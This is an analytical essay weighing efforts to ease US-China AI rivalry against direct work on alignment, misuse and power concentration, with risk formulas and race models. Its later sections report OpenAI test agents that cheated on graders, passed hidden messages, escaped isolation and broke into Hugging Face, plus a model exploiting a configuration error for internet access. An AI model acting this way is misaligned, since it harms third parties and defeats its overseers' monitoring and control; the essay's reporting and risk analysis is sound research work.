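# Easing great-power AI rivalry or working directly on AI risks: which is more tractable?

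## The claim that shared causes should come first

The United States and China lead the development of advanced artificial intelligence, and many people in Washington now speak of a race between them. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable humans. Many people who worry about catastrophe from AI think this rivalry makes several dangers worse at once. Some of them conclude that anyone who wants to reduce the danger should try to ease relations between the two powers before taking up any single risk. The alternative is direct work, such as research on making AI systems behave as intended, safeguards against their abuse, or checks on the people who control them.

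### Three risks and one rivalry

A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the break-in as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

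Misuse means that people use AI to cause serious harm, for example if a murderous cult got a model's help in designing a pathogen. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord explains why this worry grows with time. He estimates that techniques such as the gene-editing method CRISPR passed from leading scientists to students within about a year, and each time this happens, more people become able to do something terrible. He put the chance of extinction this century at one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 10,000 from natural ones.

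Power concentration means that a small group uses AI to gain power that others can no longer check. A superintelligence is a system far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the company, project leader or security agency controlling the first one would have a decisive advantage over the rest of its own country, making a coup much more likely to succeed.

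Katzke and Futerman also give one of the best accounts of how rivalry increases these risks, because they start from the two premises behind the case for racing: that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act to survive. If both are true, AI abilities probably have to improve extremely fast to produce such a large advantage. That leaves little time to develop methods of control, and each side in a race is tempted to move people and money from control research to raw capability. Racing also favours secrecy. If a government builds superintelligence quickly and in secret, the public has no say, and the few people in charge face little oversight just when their power grows most.

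The link to misuse is weaker. Katzke and Futerman list war, loss of control and power concentration as the dangers of a race, and Rendall and colleagues list defeat, war and loss of control, but neither list includes misuse. One can still infer a connection from their work. Katzke and Futerman expect rival states to steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and a thief need not keep the developer's safeguards. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. They could make the same argument just as well against rules on misuse.

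A government that understood all this might still race. Katzke and Futerman give a numerical example. Suppose American officials believe that building a superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of a disastrous loss of control. If they hold back, they see a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. Officials who consider those two outcomes equally bad would build, because 10 percent is the smaller risk. The same officials should hold back if the chance of China building one fell below 10 percent, which is roughly what advocates of easing rivalry hope to achieve.

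Some game theory also supports their view. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Katzke and Futerman think the race is instead a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint so long as it expects restraint from the other. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 points to each state and mutual racing is worth 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the one that held back gets 0. With those payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. But the result depends heavily on the low reward for racing alone. If that reward rises from 2 to 9, each state needs to see a better than even chance that the other will hold back.

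Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite lesson in 2024, that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed both that Beijing would not attack first and that Washington would care enough about safety to use the lead that way. Their own argument has a weakness, though, because they name both market competition and the arms race as reasons for programmers to loosen restraints, and companies would keep competing after any settlement between governments. The claim therefore depends on the attributable share, the fraction of a risk that would disappear if rivalry between states did. Katzke and Futerman decline to estimate how likely loss of control is, so their argument indicates that rivalry raises this risk but not by how much.

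### Risks and risk factors

The vocabulary for this kind of claim comes from Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). An existential risk is a threat that could itself destroy humanity or its long-term potential, such as an asteroid or an engineered plague. A risk factor makes such catastrophes more likely but need not be one itself. Ord borrowed the idea from studies of the global burden of disease, in which researchers count deaths from each illness and also estimate how much ill health would be avoided if nobody smoked. Rivalry between states is a shared risk factor because it raises the probability of several catastrophes.

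The method is to imagine removing a factor and ask how far total risk would drop. Ord guessed that abolishing great-power war would remove about a tenth of all existential risk this century. He put the total at one in six, so the reduction would be about one in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. The risk from asteroids is far less than 1 percent. By that measure, a diplomat who calms relations between Washington and Beijing may be working on a bigger problem than an astronomer who tracks asteroids, even though only the astronomer seems to be working on extinction. The factors' shares of the risk overlap, so they need not add up to one. Once war is removed, removing another factor will reduce risk by less than it would have alone.

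Ord, a philosopher, offers these as his own judgements. They concern war and existential risk as a whole, so the one-tenth figure does not automatically apply to rivalry short of war and its effect on AI.

### Where the next dollar goes

Ord himself called the idea of risk factors dangerous. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he worried that people would use it to justify generic work on whatever they already cared about. A factor can also be so large that "almost everything actually bears upon it", so each person's contribution is tiny and may be impossible to target.

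Someone with few resources may do more good by treating one effect of a shared cause than by working on the cause itself. Suppose a street's high water table makes a house damp, and the damp rots the joists, stains the plaster, corrodes the wiring and worsens a child's asthma. New drains under the street would end all four problems, but they cost $2 million, the water company already has engineers working on them, and the owner has only $500. That would cover one four-thousandth of a project that does nothing until it is finished, whereas spending it on the wiring might prevent a fire. The $500 would be better spent on the drains if the whole project had stalled for want of a $500 survey. Much of the disagreement about great-power relations is over whether a similarly small contribution could unblock progress there.

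Three criteria allow a more exact comparison: leverage, neglectedness and tractability. Leverage is how far total risk would fall if a problem shrank by a given proportion, and shared causes score much higher on it. (According to the EA Forum, the philosopher William MacAskill and two co-authors use the term differently, for how existing work affects the value of further work.) Neglectedness is how few people and how little money already go to a problem. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* contrasts global health, which receives about $300 billion a year, with factory farming, which receives under $100 million. These figures are old, but at those levels another million dollars would add about 0.0003 percent to spending on the first and more than 1 percent to spending on the second. Tractability is how much of a problem a given amount of extra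 effort would solve. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance neglectedness tractability* describes the usual version of this framework, which has importance in place of leverage, as informal, although 80,000 Hours has turned it into a formula. A further test is whether the work could raise the risk it was meant to lower.

Two years before Ord's book, Brian Tse assessed great-power conflict by much the same criteria in *Risks from Great Power Conflicts* (Tse, 2018), a talk to the effective altruism movement, which tries to find where money and work do the most good. He compared such conflict to tobacco, a single cause of many kinds of death. He cited India, which developed nuclear weapons after its 1962 war with China, as a sign of the risks that frightened states will take with technology, and he feared that countries competing over AI would sacrifice safety research. He thought the subject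 still mattered in practice despite the long peace since 1945. In a 2015 poll, 50 international relations experts gave a median 5 percent chance that a nuclear conflict between great powers would kill at least 80 million people within twenty years.

Tse's verdict on neglectedness was mixed. Peace movements, whole academic disciplines and governments already attend to war, and the American government alone budgets tens of billions of dollars for nuclear security. But he saw gaps in nuclear policy work outside the United States and in research on how new technologies could set great powers against one another. He was least sure about solvability, and called his own remarks on it "pretty speculative". Dialogue may achieve little where interests do not already align, and trade may keep the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. He thought great-power conflict might turn out to be a major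 cause that people had overlooked, but he mainly recommended more research, which is a much weaker position than saying it should come first.

### What "easing rivalry" could mean

Easing rivalry can mean at least three things: preventing a war, slowing the race to build more powerful AI, or cooperating on safety while the race continues. Success in one does not guarantee success in the others, and sometimes the aims conflict. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided war with each other for four decades while building tens of thousands of warheads. Katzke and Futerman think a state that fears permanent inferiority might rationally bomb its rival's data centres, which would slow the race by starting a war. They also note that a trailing state has less reason to strike if it thinks it can still win, but that would require a very close race, which would leave no one a safety margin.

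The aims also affect different risks. Preventing war removes one disaster and one incentive for reckless development, but much of the risk does not depend on fighting. Effective Thesis' *Preventing Great Power Conflict* (2022), a short guide for students, points out that greater conflict between major powers weakens international coordination even when no war follows. Slowing the race best fits the promise of lowering three risks at once, since the extra time could go to control research, safeguards and public argument about who should hold such power. It also looks the hardest to achieve. Rendall and colleagues ask whether states could verify an agreement and would accept the monitoring, and they expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

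They are more hopeful about joint safety research, which they think might succeed even if other initiatives fail, because it raises the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to align it. That helps mainly with misalignment. The risk of power concentration stays about the same, because a system that faithfully does what its owners want doesn't protect other people from those owners.

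It is unclear whether China is racing the United States to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China, at least in public, talks or acts as if it were trying to get there first, though they think American talk of a race could push it into one. If they are right, some of the most useful work on rivalry would be correcting the belief in Washington that China is already racing.

Most proposals still involve the two sides meeting. In official talks, which diplomats call track one, representatives speak for their governments. In track-two dialogue, scientists, scholars or former officials meet without speaking for their governments, so they are freer to try out ideas. Tse leaned towards this kind of contact, along with collaboration between laboratories, because he thought the United Nations was too slow for AI. A confidence-building measure is a limited step that lowers the chance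 of misreading a rival, such as a hotline or a rule requiring notice of military exercises.

Ten cases test the claim. Two concern how much there is to gain from easing rivalry: 80,000 Hours' rating of great-power war as a cause, and the training pauses of 2026, which offer evidence on how much state rivalry drives AI developers. Three show how each of the three diplomatic tools has performed: the unofficial dialogues between Chinese and Western AI scientists, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement with the crisis hotlines that came later, and the official US–China talks on AI between 2024 and 2026. Chip export controls are included because easing tension over them could backfire. Direct work gets one case for each risk: technical alignment, restricted release of models with dangerous biological and cyber abilities, and measures against AI-enabled seizures of power. The tenth case, verification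 tools for an agreement to slow AI development, involves both direct work and diplomacy, because engineers can work on the tools before relations improve and governments would need them before they could trust a deal.

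## How 80,000 Hours rated great-power war, and the arithmetic of comparing causes

In 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, the researcher Stephen Clare argues that a great-power war is more likely than many people suppose and could be worse than any war before it. He still advises most readers to work on a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, unless they are unusually well suited to foreign policy. His reasons translate fairly directly into a formula, which makes clear what someone would have to believe to reach the opposite conclusion.

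### From the odds of war to the odds of catastrophe

Clare starts from the historical record of about two major great-power wars per century over the past 500 years, or a 2 percent chance each year. At that rate, the chance of at least one more by 2100 would be about 80 percent. The rate may have fallen, since the great powers have not fought each other directly since 1945, and nuclear deterrence, the spread of democracy, trade and international institutions could each help explain why. But even at 2 percent a year, the world would have had a one in five chance of avoiding such a war for eight decades by luck, so the long peace is only modest evidence that the danger has fallen. Clare also takes account of forecasts, and puts the chance of a war before 2050 at about 30 percent.

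Most wars that met his definition would not threaten civilisation. He requires only 1,000 battle deaths in a year, with at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side. In 2023, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of a third world war with more than 10 million deaths before 2050 at 20 percent.

Estimating the risk of extinction takes much more guesswork. In a standard dataset of 95 wars between states since 1816, the median war killed 8,000 soldiers, but the average is 334,000 because a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a curve to those figures, which implies that any new war has at least a one in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. With fifty wars in a century, the risk would be about 1.5 percent. Clare thinks this is too high, since such a war would have to be more than 100 times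 larger than the Second World War and leaders would have strong reasons to stop it. His other method is to assign 0.005 percent each to nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional fighting, for a total of 0.025 percent, one-sixtieth of the first estimate.

Clare settles on a 0.025 to 1 percent chance that a war this century directly causes human extinction. He doubles both figures to allow for wars that humanity survives but that leave the world permanently worse, perhaps because a dictatorship won. His main estimate is therefore a 0.05 to 2 percent chance that a war this century directly causes an existential catastrophe. He admits that every estimate behind this range has serious weaknesses.

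With the word "directly", Clare leaves out cases where tension breaks down cooperation and somebody then deploys a dangerous AI system by mistake. The argument for easing rivalry first depends on those cases. He tried to include them in the *Great power conflict report*, which he wrote for Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. The report traces five routes from tension to catastrophe: failures of global cooperation, technological disasters, nuclear war, a lasting totalitarian regime, and a war that leaves humanity too weak to withstand the next disaster. In his model, most of the risk comes from breakdowns in cooperation and from new technologies such as advanced AI. But the model relies on his own subjective estimates for each step, and the evidence is weakest for the routes that contribute most of the risk.

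### A crowded field with gaps

Clare's verdict on neglectedness depends on an estimate of how many people work on the problem. He assumes that 250,000 American government employees work on matters broadly related to great-power war, and that 5 percent of their effort goes to the issues he cares about. Adding the same share of 10,000 people at universities and think tanks brings the total to the equivalent of about 13,000 people, and including other countries could double or triple it. 80,000 Hours had earlier estimated that about 400 people work on existential risks from AI, but that figure is old and almost certainly too low now. Brookings (2025) describes a similar imbalance in public attention, with an American strategic debate so fixated on great-power war that it obscures other existential threats, most notably AI.

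He is also pessimistic about solvability. Scholars of international relations disagree about when deterrence works and whether trade and diplomatic contact make states more peaceful, so an official who gains influence may not know what to recommend, and some advice could do harm. Clare thinks nuclear arsenals may have made great-power wars about ten times deadlier but also about ten times less likely. If both guesses are right, the effects cancel, and a campaigner for smaller arsenals can't tell whether success would reduce or increase deaths.

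This is partly why he suggests narrower work. He thinks the world badly needs experts who understand both geopolitics and the risks from advanced AI, and he would like some of them to focus on how the United States and China deal with each other over AI. They might organise unofficial dialogues, improve crisis hotlines or study the effects of sanctions and export controls. Someone doing this work would be addressing rivalry and AI risk at once, so the choice between the two is less stark than it looks in a ranking of causes.

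When 80,000 Hours published its profile of great-power war in 2023, it ranked such a war below its highest priorities, mainly because the problem seemed less neglected and harder to solve. It now places great-power war "among the top problems we'll face as humanity develops advanced AI systems", a group that also includes the risks from AI itself. Despite the higher rating, Clare still warns in the summary that direct work on AI, biological or nuclear risks may have more impact.

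### Small budgets and large ones

Private money looks much scarcer than staff. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* puts philanthropic funding for backchannel diplomacy involving the United States, including track-two dialogue, at $1 million to $4 million a year. Founders Pledge is one of the largest funders of this work and asks donors for money to expand it, so it has an interest in calling the work neglected.

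The fund's own grants are small. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* lists $1.68 million for ten projects, including $390,000 for three grants for US–China dialogues on advanced AI. But the fund took in $8.25 million that year and still had $7.46 million available in December. Founders Pledge attributed this partly to strong donations late in the year and planned to spend most of the money soon. Even so, the balance could mean that good projects are scarcer than money.

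Nuclear security has a larger budget, but it is still small by government standards. In *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a Founders Pledge guide for donors, Ruhl (2023) put philanthropic spending at about $47 million a year before the MacArthur Foundation, which supplied roughly a third of it, withdrew. Ruhl advises donors to use small sums to influence how governments spend their budgets. In the early 1990s, MacArthur and the Carnegie Corporation spent perhaps $5 million to $10 million on work that included a Harvard report on the danger of loose Soviet warheads. Congress passed the Nunn–Lugar Act in 1991, and by 2005 the American government had spent more than $5 billion on securing and destroying weapons from the former Soviet Union. If the foundations spent $10 million and deserve a tenth of the credit, each dollar they spent led to $50 of public spending. The government program eliminated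 more than 7,500 warheads, so by the same reckoning each $1 million from the foundations led to the destruction of about 75.

A multiplier of 50 would outweigh most differences between causes, but Ruhl chose this case because it succeeded. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, and Senators Nunn and Lugar were already considering a bill. A fair average would include the reports that nobody in Congress acted on. Donors to direct work can also try to influence governments, so such leverage is not unique to diplomacy.

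Experts also disagree about which interventions help. Ruhl thinks even complete nuclear disarmament could backfire if states replaced their warheads with biological weapons, since a single stolen sample of an engineered disease could infect the whole world. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* describes technological rivalry as a root cause of catastrophic risk. The charity found little philanthropy aimed at the problem, but it was unsure whether some effects of competition raise or lower risk. It called tractability the biggest concern because states have strong incentives to compete.

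### What each kind of work acts on

To compare easing rivalry with direct work, take each risk's probability *p* and its attributable share *a*. Suppose that diplomats cut rivalry by a proportion *r* and that the part of each risk due to rivalry shrinks in step. If the risks are small enough to add together, then:

Gain from easing rivalry = *r* × (*a*₁*p*₁ + *a*₂*p*₂ + *a*₃*p*₃)

Direct work that cuts only the first risk by a proportion *d* gains *d* × *p*₁.

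Suppose, for illustration, that misalignment carries a 6 percent risk of existential catastrophe, that misuse and power concentration carry 2 percent each, and that 30 percent of each risk is attributable to rivalry. Rivalry then accounts for 1.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3 percentage points. Alignment research acts on all 6 points of misalignment risk, whatever the cause. A project that cuts misalignment risk by 1 percent lowers total risk by 0.06 points, and diplomats would have to cut rivalry by 2 percent to match it.

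This result holds even though rivalry affects three risks and alignment research only one, because in the example 70 percent of each risk has other causes, such as commercial competition or technical difficulty, which diplomacy doesn't reduce. The answer depends heavily on rivalry's share of each risk. If that share were 10 percent, diplomats would need six times the proportional cut that alignment researchers achieve, while at 60 percent they would need the same proportional cut. Nobody has measured the true share, although the training pauses of 2026 offer some evidence about it.

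Easing rivalry compares better with work on the smaller risks. Work on misuse can reduce only 2 points of risk, so diplomats could match it with a proportional cut two-thirds as large. This comparison is the relevant one for someone who has no talent for alignment research and is choosing between biosecurity and diplomacy.

So far the example assumes that diplomacy always helps. Suppose instead that it has a 25 percent chance of making things worse by as much as its backers hoped to improve them. The expected gain falls to 75 percent minus 25 percent, or half, of the original figure, and diplomats need four times the proportional cut. In general, a probability *q* of an equal and opposite effect multiplies the gain by 1 − 2*q*. At 40 percent only a fifth of the gain remains, and at 50 percent none does. If failure did three times as much harm as success does good, a 25 percent chance of failure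 would cancel the expected gain.

Direct work can backfire too. If alignment research has a 10 percent chance of an equal and opposite effect, the multiple that diplomats need drops from 4 to 3.2. The risk of backfiring therefore counts against easing rivalry only to the extent that diplomacy is more likely than direct work to do harm. Whether it is more likely is part of the dispute over chip export controls.

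### The limit on the bonus for breadth

The formula also limits how much easing rivalry can gain from affecting several risks at once. No attributable share can exceed 1, so no term in the sum can exceed the largest risk. With three risks, easing rivalry can therefore be worth at most three times as much as direct work on the largest one, for the same proportional cut. It reaches that limit only if the three risks are equal and rivalry is wholly responsible for all of them. With risks of 6, 2 and 2 points, the most it could be worth is 10 divided by 6, or about 1.7 times as much.

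Tractability and neglectedness have no such limit. Suppose a 1 percent increase in the people working on a problem always produced the same proportional progress. On Clare's headcounts, an extra person would then achieve about 32 times as much on AI risk as on great-power war. If ten times as many people now work on AI risk as Clare counted, an extra person would still achieve more than three times as much there, enough to cancel the largest possible bonus for three risks.

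But headcounts depend on how the field is defined. Probably few of the 13,000 work on AI. If the field is backchannel diplomacy involving the United States, another $1 million would raise philanthropic spending by 25 to 100 percent. So a good argument for working on rivalry has to be about a particular neglected project, and its backers should compare that project with the most promising neglected one in direct work. It would be misleading to compare a small dialogue with all of alignment research, or the State Department with a small alignment laboratory.

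Clare's calculation works in much the same way. In the 80,000 Hours profile, he counts easing tension as reducing five risks at once, which gives it the full fivefold bonus for breadth. He guesses that reducing the chance of conflict is at least 10 times harder than reducing a specific risk by the same amount. Ten divided by five is two, which fits his advice to choose great-power work only if you would be at least two or three times better at it. He doesn't derive the 10, and he calls the calculation very rough. If the true figure were below five, his conclusion would reverse. However, the fivefold bonus is generous, because it treats five very unequal risks as equal and attributes all of them to conflict.

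### Adding war as a fourth risk

An advocate of easing rivalry could fairly object that the example leaves out war. Clare's range for catastrophe directly due to war adds between 0.05 and 2 points. If all of that risk is attributable to rivalry, the total that diplomats act on rises from 3 points to between 3.05 and 5. The low figure changes almost nothing, but with the high one, diplomats need only 1.2 times the proportional cut that alignment researchers do.

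| Assumptions | Points that easing rivalry acts on | Proportional cut needed, as a multiple of alignment's | The same, with a 25% chance that diplomacy backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three risks, shares of 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Three risks, shares of 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Three risks, shares of 0.6 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Shares of 0.3, plus war at 0.05 points | 3.05 | 1.97 | 3.9 |
| Shares of 0.3, plus war at 2 points | 5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

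A share of 1 is probably too high for work on US–China rivalry over AI. Clare's range also covers wars involving Russia and India. He thinks Taiwan is the most likely trigger for a US–China war, and the two countries could still fight over it even if they settled all their disputes about AI. His range covers a century, so anyone who uses it has to estimate the other three risks over the same period.

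The choice of which catastrophes to count matters more. The example counts only existential ones, so a war that killed 66 million people, as the Second World War did, might add nothing to the total. Anyone who gives those deaths substantial weight in their own right has a much stronger reason to work on great-power relations.

### When the simple sum fails

Adding risks together causes little error when they are small. If 6, 2 and 2 percent are independent chances, the total risk is 9.7 percent instead of 10, and the multiple that diplomats need rises from 2 to about 2.03. When risks are large, the bonus for breadth can exceed its limit of three. Suppose three independent catastrophes each had a 50 percent chance of happening. Humanity would have a 12.5 percent chance of escaping all three. Eliminating one would raise that to 25 percent, a gain of only 12.5 points, because the other two could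 still happen. Eliminating all three would gain 87.5 points, seven times as much. Someone who thinks that the risks are large and that diplomacy could reduce them enormously therefore has reason to value breadth above the limit. For small reductions, the bonus is still at most three, even with risks this large, and few people choosing a career or a grant can expect to achieve more than a small reduction.

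The proportional cut in rivalry is harder to estimate because nobody knows how to measure it. Clare asks readers to imagine a "tension metre" that works like a thermometer. He knows of a 1974 proposal to build something similar by comparing countries' actual military spending with their predicted spending, but of no attempt to develop it since. Without a scale, no one can check whether a dialogue cut rivalry by 2 percent or by 0.02 percent. The formula also assumes that every step down the scale does equal good. But relations may have to improve a lot before either government is willing to slow anything down, in which case a small improvement would achieve nothing by itself.

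Another assumption is that direct work affects only its own target. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models how rivals can sometimes make a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. If alignment methods were worth sharing in such a pact, research on them might also ease rivalry. Suppose every 1 percent cut in misalignment brought a 0.5 percent cut in rivalry. Alignment research would then act on the equivalent of 7.5 points instead of 6, and to match it, diplomats would have to cut rivalry by 2.5 times the percentage by which the research cut misalignment.

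Spillovers can also count against direct work. If more obedient systems made it easier for their owners to seize power, so that every 1 percent cut in misalignment raised the risk from power concentration by 1 percent, alignment research would have a net effect on only 4 points, and the multiple would fall to 1.3. Both spillovers are invented and fairly large, but neither changes the answer as much as the tenfold difference in difficulty that Clare guesses.

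## The 2026 training pauses as a test of how much state rivalry drives AI risk

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American AI start-ups, both halted parts of their work for safety reasons, even though the United States and China had no agreement to slow down. These pauses are rare evidence about how much of the risk from AI is due to rivalry between states. They are weaker evidence than they seem that state rivalry was never the main reason companies hurried, partly because the standard model of an AI race leaves room for caution even when rivalry is intense.

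### A race in which safety costs speed

Several later models build on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

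A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much each team minds another winning. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ, the range of capabilities, is large, a team gains less by skimping on precautions, because dropping a few rarely changes who wins.

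Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, since either AI would work with probability *s* and the team values its own success more by *e*. The cut therefore gains the team ε*se*/μ. It also costs ε/*n*, because the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway and its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. Teams have no reason to change their safety once the gain equals the cost, which gives:

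*s* = μ / (*ne*), or 1 if that comes to more than 1

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is safety. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. Halving enmity to 0.5 doubles safety and cuts the chance of disaster to 50 percent. Halving it again, to 0.25, cuts the chance to zero. In this model, reducing enmity never raises the chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

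But every disaster in the model comes from skimping on safety, and a team that chooses complete safety is certain to succeed. In the model, then, all of the risk is due to enmity by assumption. Real developers can't be certain of safety, however careful they are, so some risk would remain even if nobody were racing.

The teams can also be companies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same equations to study a promise by AI companies to share enormous profits. If the enmity that matters is between OpenAI and Anthropic, a summit between presidents would not reduce it. The number of teams matters too. With five teams, μ = 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 90 percent, and halving enmity lowers it only to 80 percent. Merging the five teams into two would lower it to 75 percent, but it would also leave the technology in fewer hands, which is a bad trade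 for anyone worried about power concentration.

### How information, catching up and safety research can backfire

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability has a reason to cut safety if it turns out to be weak. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and it sets its safety at its lead divided by enmity, up to a limit of 1. A leader with a rival close behind therefore takes very few precautions. For two teams and μ = 0.5, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

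| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 | Part of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 50% | One third |
| Its own capability | 83% | 78% | One fifteenth |
| Every team's capability | 83% | 67% | One fifth |

Halving enmity helps five times as much in the top row as in the middle one, though the two rows differ only in what the teams know. So even someone who accepted the whole model couldn't say how much improving relations would help without knowing how clearly Washington and Beijing see their own and each other's progress.

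*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) complicates the earlier finding about information. It models states that may learn they are far apart in the race, and so compete less, or that they are close, and so cut safety drastically. Public information was usually less risky than private information, except in races where a small lead almost guarantees victory. A diplomat who persuades two governments to share more about their AI systems therefore can't be sure of reducing the risk.

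*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In this model, helping the trailing state catch up has an equally uncertain effect. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is too weak to have much chance, it doesn't deploy the risky technology until it catches up, so closer competition raises the danger. If the two are bitter enemies and the trailing state is fairly capable, it takes the risk while it is behind and becomes more careful once it has caught up.

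In the same model, better safety technology can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a state uses a weak version of some weapon, with a 1 percent chance of disaster, because a stronger version carries a 20 percent chance. If engineers cut the stronger version's risk to 8 percent, the state may switch to it, raising the risk it runs from 1 percent to 8 percent. This happens only when states are holding back from the riskiest version. If they already use it, the same engineering cuts their risk from 20 percent to 8 percent.

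*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the worry about laggards with experimental evidence. In its theoretical part, two developers each choose to be always safe or always unsafe. If an unsafe developer has less than about a 52 percent chance of losing everything, both choose to be unsafe, and above about 92 percent both choose safety. Between those figures either outcome is stable, so each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, much as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Diplomacy has most to offer in that middle range, because reassurance fails at lower risks and is unnecessary at higher ones.

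The same logic can work without diplomacy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete stop to full speed. When the hazard is low, they race, and no permanent joint slowdown can hold. A greater hazard, faster progress on safety and more patience all favour slowing down. In this model, companies might begin to pause simply because they learned that their technology was more dangerous than they had thought. OpenAI made a discovery of this kind in July 2026.

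### The Hugging Face incident

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account of the break-in. OpenAI ran this test of hacking skills with fewer safeguards than it puts on its public products. It used many agents, copies of a model that work through a task on their own, and meant to keep them apart from one another and from the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck rarely stopped trying. They found a way to leave messages for each other, got onto the internet and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems in search of anything that would help them pass. Most already had the right answer through cheating but acted on the false assumption that the grader would also check how they had found it, so the attack did not improve their scores.

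Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. One of its teams noticed an agent's messages and forbidden internet use in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how much the messages mattered. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach, but it was not running its monitors on these tests. It detected the activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

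Most of this comes from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's account involves no foreign government. Haste may have contributed, since people under less pressure might have followed up the May warning before running more tests. But OpenAI doesn't say so, and a laboratory with no competitors could also set impossible tasks and leave a monitor switched off.

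### What the companies stopped

OpenAI had already suspended internal access to another model, trained for long-running tasks, because of failures its tests had missed (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored that work piece by piece.

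The next delay had a separate cause. On 7 August OpenAI said its then-unreleased Astra model might cross the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's own safety rules, and it slowed work on the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had volunteered this information. In *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Axios suggested this might be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

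OpenAI announced the best-known pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and said its new monitoring needed roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors. But smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and said it planned to release the model soon, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

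A second pause came in September, after a model in training exploited a configuration error and got limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents try to escape, and they found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that connected the training systems to the outside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI then resumed training with internet access cut off.

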